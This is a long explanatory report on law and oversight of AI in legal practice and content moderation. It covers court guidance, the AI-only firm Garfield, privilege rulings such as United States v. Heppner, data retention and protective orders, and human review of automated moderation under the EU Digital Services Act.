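In both cases, the parties' lawyers noticed the mistakes. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so the remedy was to correct or replace the order. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases, which is a stricter check than most courts require of lawyers.

The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance the same month. It allows judges and staff to use AI but tells them to verify the output and cautions against delegating decisions to it. California required any state court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy that includes checking its output. In England, guidance tells judges to check any information from AI before relying on it, and says that public chatbots are a poor way to find new law. These rules still allow drafting tools, and some Los Angeles judges can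 now use one called Learned Hand to summarise motions and draft civil rulings.

### Garfield AI

Garfield AI, an English law firm that recovers unpaid debts, goes further than any of these tools by handling small claims of up to £10,000 from the first letter to the trial documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in May 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Approval took eight months, according to Law Gazette.

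The SRA checked how the firm would control quality, protect client information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also barred the system from proposing case law. Garfield does not advise on the merits of a case either (The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*). A rule-based program controls the overall process and the language model works within it, which Garfield's co-founder Philip Young says greatly reduces invented content (International Bar Association's *Future of law*).

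The client must approve every step, which is prior review by someone who usually has no legal training. A freelancer can tell whether a letter states the right amount and invoice date, but probably not whether it makes the right legal argument. The ban on case law helps by removing the kind of error she would be least able to catch.

Lawyers review the work separately. At launch, Young, a solicitor, said he was checking every document the system generated and would move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in it (Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). This resembles the stages in Utah's prescribing pilots, but Young decides when to move on and has not published a required level of agreement. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

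Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Its client, a freelance HR consultant, paid Garfield about £400, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim (Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026)). The system prepared the case, and a human barrister presented it. The firm told Legal Cheek it had processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim. These figures suggest the service is useful for debts too small to justify a solicitor's fees. They don't show how often its documents were wrong, or how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary reminder.

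### The American ban on unauthorised practice

An American version of Garfield would face two obstacles. Every state bars people without a licence from practising law, and software that gives advice tailored to someone's case may fall under that ban. Most states also stop non-lawyers from owning law firms, and Garfield's other co-founder, Daniel Long, is a physicist.

Some states have loosened these rules. Texas has long exempted legal software from its definition of practising law if the product clearly states that it does not replace a lawyer's advice. Arizona has licensed firms with non-lawyer owners since 2021, but each must have a compliance lawyer, and licensed lawyers still do the legal work. Utah's Supreme Court went further in 2020 and opened a supervised pilot scheme that let companies apply to offer legal services through non-lawyers or software.

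Consumer law applies even where the licensing rules do not. The Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in 2025.

The ban does not stop people from representing themselves, so they can still use a chatbot to write their own court papers. Under Rule 11, they must sign the papers and take responsibility for them, but they may not know how to look up a case. Nobody qualified has to check the papers before the judge sees them.

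## Client confidentiality and the use of AI in legal work

A lawyer who checks every citation in an AI draft can still harm her client by entering confidential information into the tool. The tool needs the facts of a case to draft anything useful, and many of those facts are secret. In the United States, the professional duty of confidentiality, attorney-client privilege, and work-product protection cover different material, and giving that material to an AI provider affects each protection differently.

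### Confidentiality, privilege and work product

The duty of confidentiality is the broadest protection for client information. Under Rule 1.6 of the ABA's model rules, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case, whoever supplied it, unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. She must also make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks. The duty applies both in and out of court, and a lawyer who breaches it can face discipline. But it doesn't entitle her to defy a court order to produce documents.

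Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice. The client can refuse to disclose them even to a court, but usually loses that right by voluntarily sharing them with an outsider.

Work product covers material that a party or its representative prepares for litigation. An opponent can get it only by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent, and a lawyer's own opinions and theories have stronger protection. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than privilege, because a party that shows the material to an outsider generally loses the protection only if the outsider is an opponent or is likely to pass the material to one.

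Suppose a client emails her lawyer a signed supply contract and asks whether she can end it. The supplier threatens to sue, and the lawyer writes herself a memo on how to win. The duty of confidentiality covers the contract, the email and the memo. Privilege covers the email but not the contract, which existed before the client asked for advice. The memo is work product. If the lawyer pastes all three into a public chatbot, she may breach her duty of confidentiality for all three and put the privilege in the email at risk. The memo will probably remain work product, because the supplier still can't see it. Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026) explains that an exchange with an AI tool can have either privilege or work product protection without the other.

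### United States v. Heppner

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, former chief executive of the financial company Beneficient, received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. On his own initiative, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. He entered some information he had learned from his lawyers, and later gave the lawyers the reports. When FBI agents searched his home in November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner claimed that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine, and prosecutors agreed to set them aside until the judge ruled on the claim.

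In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims. He believed no American court had faced the question before. He found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for privilege, and probably all three.

To be privileged, a communication must be between client and lawyer. Judge Rakoff thought this alone settled the matter, because Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had argued that typing into an AI tool is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. He answered that using a word processor doesn't make anything privileged either, and that privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a licensed professional. That answer is incomplete, because a client who types notes for her lawyer in an online word processor doesn't normally lose the privilege in them. He also needed his finding on confidentiality to treat Claude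 differently.

Rakoff found that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. In a footnote, he added that Heppner had waived the privilege in anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude. The footnote may matter more to other clients than the rest of the ruling, because it exposes advice that was privileged until then.

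The last requirement is that the purpose be legal advice, which the judge found less clear-cut. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, but conceded that they hadn't told him to. The question was therefore whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't provide any. The documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers.

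The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. They also accepted that the documents had affected their strategy but had not reflected it when Heppner wrote them. Rakoff held that the documents had never qualified as work product, so their disclosure to Anthropic made no difference to that part of the ruling. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an NDNY Federal Court Bar Association article that defends the ruling on privilege, describes the result as a waiver of both protections, but Rakoff found no waiver of work-product protection.

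Eslinger (2026) reports in *Ex-Beneficient CEO Convicted in $150M Shell Co. Fraud* that a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and other charges on 7 May 2026.

### Using a chatbot at a lawyer's direction

Rakoff left open a different result if a lawyer had directed the work. He wrote that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent. Courts have long extended privilege to these professionals, such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances.

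A lawyer's instruction would help with the first and third requirements of privilege, but it wouldn't change the provider's privacy policy. Legal 500's *The Risk Radar* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't resolve whether an instruction could overcome that problem. In the work product claim, however, the missing instruction was the main defect. A client whose lawyer tells her to prepare a timeline of events with a public chatbot would therefore have a fairly strong claim to work product and an uncertain claim to privilege.

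A business account with stricter terms would help with confidentiality, but Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) warns that such terms don't create either protection by themselves. An employee who asks the company's approved tool about a legal problem without involving a lawyer still isn't communicating with one.

The ruling is narrower than some of the reaction to it suggests. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the judge applied ordinary privilege principles and did not hold that all use of generative AI waives protection. In *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), Katten doubts that his reasoning on confidentiality would hold up if the chats were a lawyer's own research.

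### Rulings that protected AI chats

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a Michigan court reached a different result for a woman who was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) refused the defendants' request for everything about her use of AI tools in the case. He held that people who represent themselves can claim work product, and that they waive it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. ChatGPT and similar programs, he wrote, "are tools, not persons". He refused the request mainly because the defendants had filed it after the deadline, so his reasoning about AI was an alternative ground and carries somewhat less weight.

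In March, a Colorado judge gave fuller reasons in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Braswell, 2026). She relied on the text of the federal civil rule, which protects material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyer. She also compared chatbots with email. Google can technically reach the messages in millions of Gmail accounts, but people don't lose all expectation of privacy by using Gmail. She still ordered the plaintiff to name any AI tool he had given the defendant's confidential documents, because he hadn't explained how naming it would reveal his strategy.

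Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had a lawyer but acted without him, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. The first ground is weaker, because Rakoff would probably have applied the same rule to a civil litigant. He expressly disagreed with an earlier decision in his own district that had protected a plaintiff's documents in a civil case.

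In June a New York state judge quashed a subpoena that the plaintiffs in a business dispute had served on OpenAI for an unrepresented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found *Morgan* persuasive in quashing it, but she warned the defendant that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and could lead to sanctions.

The clearest conflict with *Heppner* comes from Texas. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in *Tate Group v. Legacy* a judge read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in private and held that they could qualify as work product. The result rests on Texas's broad definition of work product. Braswell's argument about people who are their own advocates doesn't explain it, because the user was a company representative and companies generally can't appear in court without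 a lawyer. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports that the judge protected most but not all of the chats, and that the company had to list every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

Two weeks later, a Massachusetts court agreed with *Heppner*. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, the plaintiff's romantic partner had used ChatGPT for help with the case. *Client AI use can sink work product protection* (Costello and Tierney, 2026) reports that the judge ordered production of both the queries and the answers. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* quotes her calling AI "a tool not a person", as the Michigan court had. The Michigan court took this to mean that using ChatGPT disclosed nothing to anyone, while she took it to mean that ChatGPT's answers couldn't reveal the thinking of a lawyer or other representative.

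All four protective decisions concern work product, so none of them helps someone who claims that a chat with a public chatbot is privileged. Baker Donelson found no appellate review of any of the rulings at the time of its survey, and in late October Gunderson Dettmer still described the law as largely the work of trial courts. For now, people without lawyers have a good chance of keeping their chats from an opponent in a civil case, while those who have a lawyer but use a chatbot without asking the lawyer first have a much weaker claim.

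English law may be stricter about the disclosure itself. Legal 500's *Is Legal Advice Developed By Or With An AI System Legally Privileged?* (2026) reports that in *Munir*, decided in February 2026, the Upper Tribunal treated putting information into an "open-source" AI tool as placing it in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The tribunal used "open-source" to mean a public chatbot, not software whose code anyone can read. Its reasoning overstates the exposure, because strangers can't normally look up what someone typed into a chatbot. In April, a senior English judge endorsed a narrower rule that distinguishes open tools from closed ones that keep a firm's data separate.

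### Opinion 512 on informed consent

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 covers the duty of confidentiality as well as the checking of AI output. It focuses mostly on "self-learning" tools, which use what people type to improve later answers, because information a lawyer enters about one client could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before she enters information about the case into such a tool. She doesn't need consent if she only asks for general ideas and reveals nothing about the client.

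Under the opinion, consent is informed only if the lawyer explains why she wants to use the tool, what kinds of client information she would enter, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool would benefit the case. General wording in the engagement letter a client signs when hiring a firm, such as "we may use artificial intelligence in our work," is not enough because it doesn't tell the client about specific risks or benefits. The client may also have signed the letter before the firm chose a tool or anyone knew which documents the case would involve.

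An adequate request might tell the client that the lawyer wants to put the draft contract, including the price, into a named chatbot for a summary, that this would save three hours of fees, that the provider may train on the contract, and that the chatbot could conceivably reveal some of its terms in answer to a competitor's question. Many clients would refuse, and the lawyer would then look for a tool that doesn't train on inputs. The rule therefore probably affects which tools lawyers use more than it produces signed consents.

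A client can consent to release her lawyer from the duty of confidentiality, but a judge may still find that the disclosure waived privilege. She also can't consent on behalf of the other company in a contract, which may have its own confidentiality agreement with her.

*The Risk Radar* argues that the professional rules suggest lawyers should warn clients about using public AI tools on their own. A warning takes almost no effort, and one might have prevented all 31 documents in Heppner's case.

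### One contract in four services

Suppose a company is negotiating to buy a rival, and its lawyer wants an AI summary of the draft purchase contract, which contains the price.

When a lawyer puts a contract into a consumer chatbot, the provider stores it with the rest of the chat. Depending on its terms and the user's settings, the provider may train on the text, and some of its staff may read it, for example when they investigate misuse. *Every Prompt Leaves A Record* (2026), from the law firm Katten, explains that a court can order the lawyer to produce the chat because she can log in and export it, so she probably controls it. It adds that an opponent can also try to subpoena the provider.

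Deleting a chat may not erase the client information in it. In the copyright litigation that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, but the district judge upheld the order. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already saved. If a lawyer had pasted a client's contract into ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI would have kept a copy because of a lawsuit unrelated to the client.

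The order to keep logs did not require OpenAI to hand them over, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names protects most users well enough, but it would protect the contract less well because the price and the description of the business might identify the deal.

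If a lawyer enters a contract into a business service that is barred from training on inputs, the contract will not end up in a later model, so a competitor can't extract it by prompting that model. The provider may still store the contract for a time, and the firm's own administrators can often read the chat history. A court can order either of them to produce what it holds. The OpenAI order showed the difference between a promise not to train on data and a promise not to keep it. The order covered ChatGPT Team, a business plan whose chats OpenAI did not use for training by default, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from keeping their data.

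Under zero data retention, the provider processes the text but doesn't store it afterwards, with exceptions that vary by provider. The provider then normally has no copy to read, leak or hand over to a court. Other copies may survive. The firm will probably save the summary in its own files, where a court can reach it. Many legal products also run on another company's model, and the seller may keep a history even if the model's owner does not, so the firm needs both companies to agree to zero data retention.

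If a law firm runs an AI model on its own machines, no AI provider receives a client's contract, so none can read it or hand it over under subpoena. The firm still has the contract and can be ordered to produce it. It also has to secure the machines itself, and a small firm may do that worse than a large provider would.

An AI tool can send files stored on a lawyer's own computer to a model running elsewhere. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a man defending a trademark case without a lawyer stored Airbnb's confidential documents on his hard drive and gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that a magistrate judge in Kansas rejected that defence on 2 December 2026, holding that giving the program access to the files amounted to submitting them. A court order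 had required him, among other safeguards, to certify in writing beforehand that he could delete the documents from the tool, but he admitted that he couldn't vouch for the provider's backups. The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay the company's costs of briefing the sanctions motion, but refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case. He can still ask the district judge to overturn the order.

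### Protective orders, clients' rules and internal walls

The order Tillman broke was a protective order, which limits what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. These orders increasingly include terms on AI, and those terms vary enough to change which of the four services a lawyer can use.

In *Morgan*, Braswell allowed confidential documents in an AI tool only if the provider's contract bars it from storing or using inputs to train its model, bars disclosure to third parties except where essential to the service, and lets the user delete the documents on request. Anyone who relies on such a tool must keep written proof of those terms. In *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, a Connecticut case, the court adopted a stricter rule on 4 November 2026, which the parties had agreed on. It allows general business tools only if they neither train on the data nor retain it (Duane Morris, *Protecting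 AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery*, 2026). It also allows secure document-review platforms that only the lawyers on the case can open. A business service could pass the *Morgan* test, but it would fail the *Air-Evac* test for general tools if it stored chats for even a few days.

Another federal court went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. According to Baker Donelson, it barred the parties from putting even non-confidential documents from the other side into open tools, partly because nobody can retrieve data once a provider has trained a model on it.

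Braswell acknowledged that her terms would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, and that people without lawyers probably cannot afford the alternatives. She cautioned both sides against labelling too many documents confidential, since the label now also bars the other side from using ordinary AI to read them.

Clients can add their own rules. Large companies often send their law firms written terms, known as outside counsel guidelines, which may forbid generative AI on the company's work or require permission first. A firm may therefore be free to use an approved tool for one client but not for another, so it has to record each client's rules and make sure lawyers see them before they start work.

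Firms sometimes have to keep client information from their own lawyers too. If one team advises the buyer in the example and another team once advised the target, the firm may need an ethical wall, which stops each team from seeing the other's files. A shared AI tool can breach the wall even if nobody opens a restricted file. Opinion 512 warns that a self-learning tool used only inside a firm can still reveal one client's information to lawyers who shouldn't have it. The same can happen if the tool searches all the firm's documents to answer a question. Running the model on the firm's own machines doesn't solve this problem, because the lawyers who must not see the contract work at the same firm. The tool's searches have to follow the same access limits as the firm's files, and the firm has to avoid training a shared model on walled-off work.

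Even so, more lawyers worried about AI's accuracy than about confidentiality in the ABA's 2024 technology survey, published in 2025. About three-quarters of respondents cited accuracy, and just under half cited data privacy and security. These worries did not stop adoption, as the share using AI rose from 11% to 30% in a year. The survey can't show how many lawyers would have started sooner without those worries. Respondents also answered before *Heppner* gave them a concrete example of what a client could lose.

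### Records that help an opponent

A law firm has good reason to log its AI use. If a judge asks how an invented case got into a brief, a record of who checked which citation is better evidence than a lawyer's memory. But the log may also contain information that would help an opponent. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) describes it as a dated record of abandoned theories, admitted weaknesses and developing strategy.

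Once a party reasonably expects litigation, it must preserve relevant records, which Katten says include prompts, outputs and account settings. A court can penalise a party that loses them, so deleting the AI log is risky. A law firm therefore has to rely mainly on work-product protection to keep the log private.

A lawyer's own prompts are fairly well protected from disclosure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing over copyright had used ChatGPT to test whether it knew their books. A magistrate judge ordered them to hand over all their prompts and results, including the unsuccessful tests. In August 2024 the district judge reversed that decision because the lawyers' choice of questions revealed how they were thinking about the case. A California court protected lawyers' undisclosed prompts for a similar reason in *Concord v. Anthropic* in 2025. In both cases, however, the plaintiffs had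 waived protection for the prompts and outputs they relied on in their court papers.

If a lawyer accused of filing a fake citation produces part of her log to prove that she checked it, her opponent can argue that she has put the log in issue and waived her right to withhold the rest. A court might limit the disclosure to that citation, but she can't count on it.

Expert witnesses have less protection, because the other side is entitled to examine their methods. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered production of the prompts an expert had used to narrow down a large set of documents, according to Baker Donelson. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a district judge's ruling that such prompts form part of the basis for an expert's opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, which can be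 a bigger problem for an expert than having to disclose embarrassing ones.

Companies under criminal investigation face similar pressure to keep records. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its staff told an AI system to do and what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo names zero data retention as a choice prosecutors should examine for reasonableness. The memo creates no new legal duties and isn't aimed at law firms, but a company that chose the third service in the example to protect its secrets may later have to explain why.

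A company can reduce the conflict by keeping the log itself while the provider keeps nothing. The company can then use the log to answer a prosecutor or a judge. An opponent who wants the log has to ask the company, which can object, rather than a provider that may have little reason to object.

A firm can also keep its record of checks separate from the prompts. An entry might state that a named lawyer opened a case in a legal database at 4.10 p.m. and confirmed the quotation on page 12. That is useful evidence of the check, and it reveals almost nothing about strategy, unlike a prompt about the weakest point in the client's argument. Without the prompts, the record is weaker evidence of how carefully the lawyer read the case, but the firm could show it to a judge with much less risk.

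The parties can also agree in advance on whether records of AI use are work product. The *Air-Evac* order treats prompts, outputs, logs and tool settings as work product, but preserves the disclosures that experts must make and the court's power to order further disclosure for good cause. Because the parties agreed to these terms, the order doesn't establish that AI logs are work product in any other case.

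## Content moderation: human review after a complaint

On social networks, software usually removes a post first and a person reviews it only if someone complains, whereas a lawyer must check a brief before filing it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to this human review and to reasons for the removal, while American federal law generally guarantees neither.

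### One post, from removal to outside settlement

Suppose a woman who restores old kitchen knives posts a photograph of one, with a price, on a large social network. A classifier, which is software trained on posts that people have labelled, rates the post as a probable weapon sale. The score is high enough that the network's software removes the post within seconds, without human review.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as published by the Council of the EU in 2022, a social network that restricts a user's post must send the user a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement must give the facts the network relied on, the rule it applied, why the post broke that rule, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of software to find the post or decide about it. The same duty applies if the network demotes a post, stops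 its advertising income or suspends an account. It doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam from fake accounts.

She then has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the network may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". The DSA first requires human involvement at this stage. Software may not reject the complaint or restore the post by itself. American insurance laws, by contrast, let software approve a request by itself.

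The DSA's wording could allow human review in name only. The law doesn't define "appropriately qualified" staff, set a minimum review time for each complaint, or require a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. A network could argue that one employee supervising thousands of answers drafted by software is enough. But lawmakers wrote in the preamble that complaints should be "subject to human review" where companies use automated means, which supports a stricter reading.

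If she loses, or doesn't want to complain to the network first, she can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, which a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and she pays nothing or a nominal fee. The network must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. She can also go to court at any stage, and Article 22 of the GDPR may help her if an automated decision affects her seriously enough.

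### Why software acts first

Platforms send copies of their statements of reasons to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. The platforms labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Many of these decisions have little to do with speech. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to a separate site, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, that reorganises the same data.

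The figures for social media are smaller. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. If a person spent one minute on each decision, the platforms would together need about 7,100 people working eight-hour shifts every day. That would be expensive, but probably not impossible for companies of this size.

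Finding posts that break the rules is a bigger job than reviewing the ones already removed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it removed less than 1% of each day's content. Without software or user reports, people looking for violations would therefore have to read at least a hundred times as much content as was removed.

The 43% figure probably understates automation. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram, which supplied more than a third of the 630 million statements, labelled none of theirs that way, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all its decisions as made without automation, but Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the user posted the content.

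### Duties by size of company

The DSA has more requirements for larger companies. A firm is small for this purpose if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A "hosting service" stores material for its users, and an "online platform" also spreads it to the public.

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Statement of reasons, including any use of automation | All hosting services, including small firms |
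| Yearly report with indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation | All except small firms |
| Internal complaints, outside settlement and copies of statements for the public database | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Reports every six months, with accuracy by language and the number and qualifications of moderators | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

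Platforms in the last group have all these duties, regardless of how many people they employ. A user of a small forum is entitled to reasons for a moderation decision, but not to a human decision on a complaint.

### What the reasons and error rates show

The DSA requires platforms to give reasons that are as precise and specific as reasonably possible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the DSA sets no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail to provide. Most of the statements they submit cite a breach of the terms and little else. The knife seller could complain more effectively if she knew that the software had mistaken a bread knife for a combat knife, not just that she had broken a rule on "restricted goods".

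Her own notice may be more detailed than the public copy, which must leave out personal data. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real statements, also using the database copies, not the notices users received.

Published error rates for automated moderation are easy to misread. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall. The precision figure means that 96% of the posts the system flagged broke the rules, and the recall figure means that it caught 52% of all rule-breaking posts.

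These figures are compatible because most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the system catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two others. Its 48 misses and two false flags make 50 mistakes in a million decisions, so it is 99.995% accurate even though it missed nearly half of the posts that broke the rules.

Precision matters most to someone whose post has been removed. Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 4% of them were wrong, it made nearly 7 million mistakes. In January 2025, Meta gave a much worse estimate, saying that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistaken. That estimate covered an earlier period and was not limited to the EU, so both figures could be right, but outsiders can't check either.

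Other figures are harder to believe. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which would mean its software missed more than 99% of violations, though the company may have calculated the figure differently. Snapchat reported nearly 20 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains about 0.7 million.

Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, although the DSA requires them for every official language in which a platform uses automated moderation. An overall average can hide poor performance in a small language. For example, digiQ, a Slovak civic group, asked an outside settlement body to review posts that platforms had not removed. Most contained hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. The body disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases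 in which it reviewed the post.

Platforms also publish how often they reverse their decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through internal complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Complaints therefore often change the result, which would be unlikely if reviewers automatically upheld every decision. The 30% figure isn't an error rate, for the same reasons as with insurance appeals.

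### Enforcement against Meta and X

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). People who appealed on Facebook or Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. For example, if a seller appealed the removal of a photograph of a knife, the reviewer would have seen the photograph but not the seller's explanation of what it was.

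Meta avoided a fine by promising to change how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The European Commission made these commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to comply, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It will also make the form for reporting illegal content available within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the changes followed "constructive discussions". The text box and attachments should give reviewers more context, but the published details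 don't include a minimum review time.

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, for breaching duties other than human review of complaints. Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission objected to X's "blue checkmark" for verified accounts and to its advertising archive.

### The United States and voluntary appeals

No general federal law in the United States requires a platform to explain a removal or have a person review it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents most lawsuits that treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects good-faith decisions to remove material the platform considers objectionable. The knife seller would therefore probably lose if she sued an American network over her post. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and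 intellectual property law.

The First Amendment also limits what legislators can require. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that, among other things, required large platforms to explain removals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its main feed as protected expression, much like a newspaper's editorial choices. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the duty to explain was valid.

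The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The law doesn't require a person to check the request first.

Large platforms still offer appeals voluntarily. Meta also created the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, and funds it through a trust. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can apply to the board. Meta must follow the board's decision on an individual post unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on policy. The board takes few cases, so it is more useful for exposing a bad rule than for correcting millions of individual mistakes.

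### Who complains, and what delay costs

Few disputes reach an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records about 5,200 eligible disputes over Facebook in the year to March 2026, while Facebook sent about 184 million statements of reasons to the database in six months. The Appeals Centre, one of nine certified bodies, thinks platforms do too little to tell users that these bodies exist.

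People who complain aren't typical users. In 39% of the Appeals Centre's eligible disputes, someone wanted the platform to remove another person's content. Three campaigning organisations, including digiQ, brought nearly half of those disputes in which the centre reviewed the post. Someone who reported a post can complain that it stayed up, whereas the patient in the refill example had no obvious reason to complain about a mistaken approval. Review on request can therefore catch both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up, though it still depends on somebody noticing the post and pursuing the complaint.

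The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the 2,907 decisions it made after seeing the content. It decided another 7,378 cases in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content, and most of them concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions but saw the content in fewer than 150 of those it decided. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post.

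YouTube gave a different reason for withholding material in the centre's first reporting period. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data. YouTube and the centre have since agreed on terms for sharing it.

Winning may not help the user, because the decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from another body, User Rights, where Eder and Russo work. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. User Rights also had to decide many cases without seeing the content.

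Delay can make even a successful complaint worthless. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average. A Czech photographer complained to it in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. After a wait that long, the knife seller's buyer would probably have gone elsewhere. Someone who has lost an account may lose contacts and income while waiting. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for internal complaints, and platforms don't have to restore a post while its author waits.

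It is harder to establish whether internal reviewers have enough time. The 165 million appeals over two years amount to about 226,000 a day, so at five minutes each they would occupy about 2,400 people a day across all platforms, which the platforms could afford. The DSA requires platforms to publish the median time taken to decide a complaint, which includes time in the queue, but it doesn't require them to publish how long a reviewer spends reading.

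### The case for acting before review

Platforms reply that prior review would leave harmful material up for longer. If Facebook's 96% precision is right, holding 100 posts for a person to check would keep 96 rule-breaking posts online to protect four harmless ones. On Meta's own lower estimate, it would keep 80 to 90 online to protect 10 to 20. A fraudulent advertisement that reaches 10,000 people an hour would reach 60,000 more during a six-hour wait. EU lawmakers accepted this reasoning for the most urgent cases, since they wrote in the DSA's preamble that platforms are expected to act without delay on reports of threats to life or safety.

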